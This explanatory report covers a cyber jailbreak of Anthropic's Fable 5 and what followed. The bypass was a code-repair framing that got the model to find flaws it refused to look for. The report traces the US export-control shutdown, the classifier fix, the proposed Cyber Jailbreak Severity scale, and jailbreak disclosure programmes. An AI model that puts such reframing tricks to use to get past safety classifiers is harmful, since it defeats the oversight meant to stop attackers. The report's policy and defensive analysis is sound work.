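Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic stated that the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still provide information, though not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers the technique as Amazon described it, but attackers would try variations, and a classifier trained on one way of disguising a request may do worse on another.

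Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find every flaw described in the report and write the exploit demonstration. So for Amazon's own examples, the repair mostly changes which model answers. It is useful only for code that is too hard for Opus 4.8 but not for Fable 5, and Anthropic's comparison did not test that case.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish a rate. Even a small increase would affect many people, because fixing code is one of the most common things programmers ask a model to do. Moussouris's warning was therefore at least partly correct, because Anthropic could block the technique only by also blocking some of the work she wanted to protect.

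The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that Anthropic had sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already resolved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA found its first changes inadequate and asked for more. The two accounts could both be true, since safeguards can be stronger than any competitor's and still fail to stop one particular technique reliably. But if Anthropic's account is right, CAISI's researchers also thought highly of the original safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had bypassed with a request to fix some code.

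## The US export controls of June 2026

The US government had no procedure for acting on a jailbreak when it received Amazon's warning on 11 June 2026, though it had just begun to plan how to review new models. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, directing officials to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to agree on a voluntary framework with developers. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) summarised the framework as allowing developers to consult the government about models in development and share the most capable ones up to 30 days before release. Officials had not finished the framework when Fable 5 came out a week after the order. They instead used export controls, which Congress and the Commerce Department had designed mainly for goods and technical knowledge leaving the country.

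### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's Andy Jassy mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to two sources who spoke to Herrera and Nolan. Bessent did not oversee AI testing, as Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) noted, but he was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system.

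According to TechYes (2026), White House allies described a more deliberate warning, in which several technology executives contacted officials within days of the launch because they feared an imminent threat to national cybersecurity. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks, which could mean that officials asked first. Several independent warnings would have justified urgency better than one remark in a call about something else.

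At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, according to S&P Global (2026). He attributed the order to the government's own evaluation of the risks, and when members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Any evaluation of Amazon's finding must have been quick, since the order came about a day after Jassy's call.

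Officials were also worried about Anthropic before Amazon's call. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a global telecommunications firm soon after the government asked. According to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. Amazon's report may therefore have prompted the order without being the main reason for it. That would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users did not need a jailbreak.

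The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the administration first contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. But NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, drawing on Politico, reported that senior officials had spent around 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes one official as saying the controls came "after begging them for hours to work with us".

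These accounts conflict less if officials spent several hours on calls and set the deadline near the end. The 24 hours may include the time officials spent talking among themselves after Jassy's warning. Sources also differ on whether the 90 minutes came before or after the formal order. Herrera and Nolan put them before it, whereas *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, describes them as the time Anthropic had to comply. Even a day would not have been enough for a repair that later took more than two weeks, so Anthropic's realistic choice on Friday was whether to take the model down.

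Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in News Times (2026). By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone.

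### How answering a prompt became an export

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. BIS usually publishes lists of what needs a licence, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a single company through a private letter, known to lawyers as an "is-informed" letter. Just Security, a website on national security law, explained that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chip-making equipment to China. The June letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

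The controls also apply inside the United States. If an American engineer shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in Texas, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country, which the regulations call a deemed export. The rule covers colleagues on work or student visas but not permanent residents.

The order still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could comply on short notice only by cutting off access for everyone. Some of its own employees were foreign nationals, and it had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time. For example, a Canadian programmer on a work visa might use Fable 5 through a Chicago bank's internal tool. On the government's reading, giving that programmer access would be an export to Canada, but Anthropic would see only requests from the bank.

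Export controls are poorly suited to jailbreaks because a bypass works equally well for American and foreign criminals. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have cut off defenders in allied countries while leaving American criminals able to use the bypass. It stopped domestic misuse only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones.

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found some factual basis for the concern about military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do, but no precedent for using these grounds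 to restrict every foreigner regardless of country.

The biggest legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the weights or source code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown added that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests BIS didn't already have that power.

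Commerce could reply that users can extract some of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay found this unpersuasive because the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code (the machine-readable version of a program), even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source from object code. By analogy, the essay argued, access to a model should not count as an export just because users could laboriously extract some of its ability.

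The law professor Alan Rozenshtein also suggested that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. That theory would avoid the problem of what the user receives, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and named no such items. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

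### The Wassenaar precedent

Critics of the order compared it with an earlier attempt to control hacking tools under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement through which about 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. In December 2013 its members added controls aimed at companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. The new rules defined "intrusion software" as software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to take data or change how a program runs. They restricted the systems used to create and deliver intrusion software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself.

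Defenders routinely share that kind of knowledge. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product has to explain how an attack on it would work, and may send an exploit as proof. When BIS proposed a US version of the rules in May 2015, security companies objected that they would need licences for such reports and, because of deemed exports, for conversations with foreign colleagues in the same office. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences. BIS never adopted that draft, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate the rules. Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed the Amazon report, joined the US delegation.

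In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technical knowledge shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The United States published its own version of the controls in October 2021, with a licence exception covering many legitimate exports. It took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

Both episodes show how easily a control defined by what a tool can do restricts the people who use it for defence. The June order was narrower, since it affected two products for 18 days and left other models available, while the 2015 proposal threatened to regulate an entire profession permanently. But security companies could comment on the 2015 draft before it took effect, and nobody outside government had that chance in June.

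A future order might do less damage if it protected activities, as the Wassenaar exemptions do. A lone researcher reporting a flaw would then benefit as much as a large company. When Commerce relaxed the June order, it instead exempted a list of named organisations, which is easier to enforce but leaves out defenders officials don't know about.

### Should Anthropic have fixed it first?

The administration's main argument began with Anthropic's own warnings. David Sacks said on a podcast that Dario Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Sacks acknowledged some truth in the warning about the model's cyber abilities. If a company calls a model that dangerous and relies on safeguards to justify selling a public version, it seems reasonable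 to expect the company to fix a known flaw in them before it continues selling. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns had damaged the government's trust.

Anthropic had justified Fable 5's release by pointing to its safeguards, so a failure in them was a legitimate reason to reconsider it. Officials also could not have known by Friday evening how broadly the technique worked. A withdrawn model can return in a few weeks, while a successful attack on a hospital or bank may do permanent harm.

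However, every public frontier model had known weaknesses in its safeguards, so this argument needs evidence that the Amazon bypass allowed something worse than usual, which the public accounts of Amazon's report don't provide. Whether the demand for a repair was reasonable also depends on what officials would have accepted. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials at first insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no company knows how to build. They later settled for a classifier that blocked the reported technique almost every time. That was a much more reasonable standard, and Anthropic might have begun working towards it on Friday if officials had proposed it then.

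There were also less drastic options. Anthropic could perhaps have sent all code-repair requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 while it trained the new classifier. This would have annoyed programmers but kept Fable 5 available for everything else. Neither side has said publicly whether they discussed such a compromise.

### The objections to the order

The security professionals who signed the open letter urged the government to end the controls and commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks. They called Anthropic's models "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, but also complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, as Bracy reported. These two claims are in tension. Defenders lost little if other models were nearly as good, but if Fable 5 was much better, a broad jailbreak could have helped attackers a lot.

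The signatories could answer that a narrow bypass gives an attacker only a small part of the model, while a shutdown deprives defenders of the whole model. This argument is fair for Mythos 5 but weaker for Fable 5, because Fable 5's safeguards already sent most security requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed online. Security teams outside Project Glasswing mainly lost a very good general programming model.

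Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Taken literally, this is almost certainly right, since UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

Officials could avoid that result by applying a narrower standard only to models with cyber abilities above the level of Mythos. But they do not seem to have applied that standard consistently either. The largest version of GPT-5.6 did about as well as Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated network attack, and the institute had repeatedly found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. Even so, Commerce imposed no publicly known export controls on it. Anthropic's prediction of an industry-wide halt did not come true, mainly because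 the government did not treat later jailbreaks the way it had treated Amazon's.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* objected to the lack of a process. It noted that in January 2025 Trump had cancelled a Biden-era order that included a scheme for collecting developers' red-teaming results. It also described a contradiction in the administration's actions. On 5 June 2026 the administration said in a memorandum that no company should be able to disable, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system that US national security staff depend on. A week later, the government made Anthropic cut off allied governments from a model that some of them may have relied on.

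More red-teaming results might not have changed much, because the US government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Officials lacked a rule for how serious a finding must be before they act. Improvising is easier to excuse in the first such case than in later ones, but the lack of a rule also made suspicions of favouritism harder to dispel. Anthropic was already suing the administration, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of Claude. No public evidence shows that this dispute caused the export controls, but published criteria that applied equally to OpenAI and Google would have given Anthropic less reason to wonder whether it did.

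### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks reached an impasse two days later. Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June, when he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to government-approved organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. In his letter, he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and mentioned its commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the less powerful version, remained offline.

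On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that exports of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer required a licence. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quoted the letter, which also covered deemed exports. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July with the new classifier.

Anthropic announced four commitments when the controls ended, some of which continued earlier work.

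- It will give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests.
- When it learns of a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government work.
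- It will help to develop a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

The second commitment would have been the most useful in June. If Anthropic had quickly sent its own assessment of Amazon's report to the right officials, those officials might not have first heard of the bypass from an investor's chief executive. But the commitment lets Anthropic decide what counts as significant, which is partly why the company also proposed a shared severity scale.

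Commerce withdrew the restrictions but kept the power to impose them again, so the title of Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) is apt. Kessler told the House hearing in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary framework in the June executive order. That puts some pressure on companies to follow it.

### What the government can do in December 2026

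As of early December 2026, the US government has published no procedure for acting on a jailbreak report. The closest thing to one is its review framework, which officials finished around the start of August and decided not to publish. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting had agreed to the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold for covered models is classified and that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

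According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. During a government review of up to 30 days, developers would limit their own employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. This is practical, since nobody can recall a downloaded model, but the reviews won't cover one of the main alternatives available to attackers.

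The framework might not have prevented the June dispute, because it applies to models before release and Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its launch. Early government testing might have found the bypass first, but government testers had already worked on Fable 5's safeguards, and their work evidently did not prevent the dispute.

On 14 July the White House also announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which several agencies and AI companies coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. It might help patch flaws that a jailbroken model finds, but its announced purpose is to fix vulnerable software, not the safeguards on AI models. The table compares the main routes now available.

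| Route | When it applies | Force | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review framework | Before a closed model's release | Voluntary | Press accounts of an unpublished text |
| GOLD EAGLE | When someone finds a software vulnerability | Coordination between agencies and companies | Announced purpose |
| Anthropic's commitment to notify | After it learns of a significant jailbreak | Company promise | Published commitment |
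| Is-informed letter | Whenever Commerce sees grounds for one | Licence requirement backed by penalties | Often none, unless someone discloses the letter |

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. The framework was already affecting releases, so Protect Democracy argued that the public would learn the rules too late to influence them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret on 10 September. At the start of November, *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) reported that the White House cyber office had withheld all 30 records it found, totalling 60 pages, partly on national security grounds. The records could contain a procedure for handling jailbreaks, but researchers and smaller companies can't follow the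 framework's rules without access to them.

No second export-control letter restricting an AI model has become public. Commerce could have sent one confidentially, although another sudden shutdown of a popular product would be hard to hide. The government has also influenced releases without a public order. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers approved by the administration, but said this process should not become the long-term default. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, described officials in July deciding which organisations could use new models. A White House official denied that the White House approves companies' releases. After Fable 5's shutdown, a company might reasonably hesitate to refuse a government request, even though a request is legally different from an order.

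In November, Commerce issued a general rule on remote access to chips. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also formally cancels an unenforced Biden-era rule that would have controlled the weights of some advanced models. It does not establish a process for deciding when a jailbreak justifies restricting a model.

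### Reactions abroad

The shutdown affected users in other countries who had no part in the dispute. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister running for president, wrote that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and hospitals were piloting. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few hospitals could have depended on it. Their concern makes more sense as a warning about later models, which essential services might depend on when a government issues such an order.

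Neither politician was announcing government policy. The European Commission had proposed measures to strengthen Europe's own AI, cloud and chip industries earlier that month, and Canada had just published an AI strategy that emphasised sovereignty. The measures and the strategy were both in preparation before 12 June, so the shutdown did not cause them, though it may have strengthened the case for them. At the G7 summit in France the following week, Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation.

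Allies had some reason to remain worried because of how the controls ended. The 26 June approval restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, but four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international Glasswing partners. In August, people briefed on the new framework could not tell Axios whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner with early access to future models.

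## The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale and the reporting of jailbreaks

After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic outlined four criteria on 30 June, the day the export controls ended, and published a fuller draft a few days later as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Developers could use the scale to decide which findings to fix first and to discuss a finding with a government in terms both understand.

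### The four axes

Scorers rate a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from it, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could cause harm.

Scorers assess capability gain by comparing the jailbreak with scanners, public exploit collections and other available models. The top score of 4 is for output that matches the level of a human expert or greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score. If a jailbroken model reports 200 suspected flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs an expert to identify the real ones.

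Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

Ease of weaponization measures how much work it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. A jailbreak scores high if a single prompt works on the first or second try, and low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries. Anthropic separates skill in prompting language models from hacking skill, which counts under capability gain. For example, a prompt that takes a specialist 40 attempts but yields an exploit few humans could write would score high on capability gain and low on ease.

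Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A technique gets the highest score if it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

### From four scores to a level

Scorers add up the four results, and the total determines the level. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gave examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web form, is CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach it.

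Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores suits such a scale, because adding on an exponential scale amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. If every point stands for the same factor $r$, and the four scores are $g$, $b$, $w$ and $d$, then

$$\text{severity} \propto r^{\,g+b+w+d} = r^g \times r^b \times r^w \times r^d.$$

This formula is an interpretation of the draft and does not appear in it. It fits the intuition that a jailbreak is roughly twice as serious if it helps each attacker twice as much or if twice as many attackers can get it.

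Capability gain needs a special rule because a score of 0 contributes $r^0 = 1$ to the formula, which leaves the rest of the product unchanged. Without the rule, a famous and easy jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still get a high total. Under the draft, scorers therefore stop as soon as they give capability gain a 0, and they rate the finding CJS-0 whatever its other properties.

The drawback is that the rating can jump when the capability gain score goes from 0 to 1. Suppose two people score a technique that is broad, easy to use and already public. If one gives capability gain a 0, the rating is CJS-0. If the other gives it a 1, the high scores on the remaining three axes also count, so the final levels could be far apart even though the scorers differ by only one point on one axis.

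The scale also lets people raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or if combining it with another unfixed finding makes it much worse.

This rule prevents a company from calculating a high level and then lowering it. But a company that wants a low level can still give low scores on the axes, and a 0 for capability gain alone ends the scoring. It is unclear whether anyone could raise the level of a finding whose scoring ended there.

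### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

The same model behavior can receive different severity levels at different times. In the Log4Shell example described earlier, finding the flaw with a jailbroken model would have counted as serious in December 2021 but counts as CJS-0 today.

The example also shows why scorers need to be able to raise a level. A technique that found only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth because it works on a single vulnerability, even though that vulnerability was in software worldwide.

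A CJS level is meaningful only with a date, because the baseline changes over time. Publishing a vulnerability can lower the level by reducing what an attacker gains from a model that can find it, while publishing a jailbreak technique can raise the level by making the technique easier to obtain.

A moving baseline can also hide slow growth in danger. If developers released a slightly better model every three months, and each one, when jailbroken, did only a little more than the public tools of the day, every jailbreak would get a low score for capability gain. After two years, though, attackers could do far more than at the start. The low scores would be reasonable, since no single jailbreak caused much of the change, but a government that watched only CJS levels would miss the overall increase.

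### Scoring the Amazon finding twice

Fable 5 had refused to look for flaws in code, but Amazon's researchers got it to find them by asking it to fix the code instead. The scores below unofficially apply the draft to that finding. The scores in one column are based on Anthropic's account, in which many weaker models produced the same output. Those in the other are based on the most alarming account from officials, in which the technique gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5.

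| Axis | Anthropic's account | Most alarming official account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 |
| Breadth | Not scored | High, since most offensive tasks would be open |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | High, since rewording the request was enough |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Full marks or 0 |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 with full marks for discoverability, possibly lower with 0 |

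The finding fits both ends of the discoverability axis. The researchers needed only about two days, which suggests that an attacker could easily have had the same idea. But Amazon, a trusted reporter, did not publish the technique, which would earn a score of 0. A better rule would score how hard the technique is to find again and treat confidentiality separately, because keeping an easy trick secret doesn't stop other people from trying it.

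Officials also made the milder argument that the report showed more dangerous jailbreaks would follow. CJS cannot measure this because it rates techniques that someone has already found.

Katie Moussouris argued for leaving the technique alone because the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed. Under the draft, scorers may raise a jailbreak's level when no fix is in sight, so the same argument could justify rating the technique as more severe.

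The scale would therefore not have settled the June dispute, though it might have made clear to both sides what they disagreed about. Nearly all of the gap between the two columns comes from capability gain.

Anthropic also had an interest in how the scale treats capability gain, because the zero rule gives the lowest possible rating to the finding that led to its products going offline. The rule is sensible, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google took part in the drafting. But the rule makes the choice of baseline decisive, and currently the developer usually chooses it.

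### Jailbreaks that work on several models

CJS has no axis for transfer, meaning whether a technique also works on other companies' models. An earlier scoring system gives transfer a lot of weight. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, calculates a score from 0 to 10 with its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*:

$$\text{JEF} = 10 \times (0.25\,V + 0.15\,M + 0.3\,R + 0.3\,F)$$

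Here $V$ is the share of tested companies whose models the technique defeats, $M$ is the share of tested models, $R$ is the share of subjects it works on, and $F$ is the average quality of the answers. Transfer between companies and models thus makes up 40% of the score.

The two systems can rank the same jailbreaks in opposite orders. In the earlier invented example, technique P defeated five of six companies' models but gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from a free tool, while technique Q defeated one model and gave them a great deal. The table uses the share of requests each technique unblocked as $R$ and the share of tasks completed as $F$.

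| | Technique P | Technique Q |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and models affected ($V$, $M$) | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Requests unblocked ($R$) | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Tasks completed ($F$) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| JEF score | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| CJS | CJS-0 | Higher, because it has a large capability gain and wide breadth |

CJS probably gives the better guide to how much P and Q would help an attacker. JEF rewards accurate output even if it is freely available, and one of its standard tests is whether a model will produce the opening chapter of the first Harry Potter book. None of its standard tests concerns cyberattacks. 0DIN does roughly correct for availability by requiring a technique to work on at least one model not made by xAI, Mistral or Cohere, because it found those companies' models too willing to break content rules.

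However, CJS may underrate jailbreaks that transfer between companies' models. Its baseline can include "comparable publicly deployed resources", and it is unclear whether another company's model counts as one when it needs the same jailbreak. If it does, six companies affected by one technique could each cite the other five companies' models and rate the finding CJS-0, even though attackers would lose a capability if all six repaired their safeguards. Anthropic could avoid this by counting only what other models do without a jailbreak.

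A jailbreak's transfer to other models might work best as its own entry beside the severity level. Transfer determines how many companies need to hear about the jailbreak, which is separate from how much harm it could do on one model.

### What CVSS can and can't teach

Anthropic cites the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as a precedent. Software companies and security teams use it to rate ordinary flaws from 0.0 to 10.0. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) explains that version 3.1 considers how an attacker reaches the flaw, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. It also considers whether an attacker can read data (confidentiality), change it (integrity) or stop the system from working (availability).

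The inputs to a CVSS score are mostly facts about one piece of software, and a second analyst can check them. A flaw in one shop's login page doesn't get a lower score because a competitor's page has the same flaw. Scoring capability gain under CJS requires testing a changing collection of other models and deciding how much guidance each may receive, so two honest scorers are likely to disagree more often than under CVSS.

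The security newsletter Resilient Cyber welcomed the draft as a reasonable start but warned against relying on a single number. Its article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says US federal agencies long used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer matters. It cites research in which choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a decision method that considers these factors. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

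CJS has similar gaps. A jailbreak gets the same level whether it works on a customer-service chatbot or on an AI agent that can change a company's live systems. The four axes also don't record whether criminals are already using the technique. Anthropic clearly considers that important, because its June outline gave a jailbreak in active use against power grids or banks as an example of the most severe class. Anthropic would begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for jailbreaks in that class.

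Resilient Cyber still argues that the industry needs some scale to help developers choose which jailbreaks to repair first, since new ones will keep appearing. It cites a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

The newsletter's larger concern is who controls the scale. It favors merging Anthropic's work with an independent body's effort, preferably the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. AIVSS covers many kinds of AI flaws, including poisoned training data, and had reached version 0.8. The newsletter's author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS and so is not neutral, though people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also among the founders.

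Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI support CJS and want other developers to join in, but in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) they object to companies grading jailbreaks found in their own models. Companies like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to understate what testers found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the case in published statistics. This would address the weakness in the CJS rules, because an outsider could challenge a score of 0 for capability gain, which ends the scoring.

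### How researchers report a jailbreak

A severity scale is only useful if companies hear about jailbreaks. Software companies commonly run disclosure programmes that tell researchers how to report a flaw and promise not to take legal action against those who follow the rules. Many AI developers have such programmes but exclude jailbreaks from them. For example, Anthropic's general bug bounty covered flaws in its infrastructure and code, and the company asked people to report jailbreaks by email instead.

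In July, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish their findings once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same technique to other companies. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock.

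The programme doesn't pay, unlike Anthropic's earlier bounty for universal jailbreaks. Someone who has spent weeks on a cyber jailbreak gets credit at best for reporting it, and could sell it to criminals instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned of this risk when there are no well-paid legitimate channels.

Anthropic's terms for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are much stricter. Anthropic must accept the researcher into the programme, and an NDA forbids them to discuss even repaired jailbreaks without permission. OpenAI has similar terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the cyber programme is more open because of the outside pressure on Anthropic in June, rather than because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous. That may be right, but secrecy is also easier to justify for these weapons, because there is no way to fix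 people's vulnerability to a nerve agent as a software company can fix a flaw that a jailbreak reveals.

Under the proposed compromise, researchers would keep harmful answers and complete prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period. They could also inform governments and other affected developers. Companies would publish their grading rules and accept reports all year.

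According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, three other developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google argues that such programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixes require long-term work across several fields, and it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Users can flag an answer as unsafe with these buttons but can't explain the technique that produced it. Google's argument looks weaker since June, when Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique in under three weeks, though blocking one technique is easier than blocking everything similar to it.

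SpaceXAI tells researchers to report safety problems by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a record that a company knew about a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. Researchers also have legal worries, because testing for harmful answers usually breaks a product's terms of use, and a company's promise not to sue may not cover a type of flaw that its programme excludes.

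### Telling every affected developer

These gaps matter more when one technique works on several companies' models. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers to report a flaw that affects several AI services to each one separately, which is harder if some have no reporting channel. A researcher with a jailbreak that works on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok would have to follow four sets of rules, and an NDA signed with one company might forbid telling the others.

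Developers also have a private channel for sharing jailbreak reports. In testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, Meserole (2026), who runs the Frontier Model Forum, said the Forum's six member companies had set up an information-sharing mechanism. Google and Meta can therefore learn of a jailbreak from another member even though they have no public programme for reporting jailbreaks. Neither SpaceXAI nor the Chinese company behind Kimi is a member. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the channel, since outsiders can't currently tell how many reports it carries each year.

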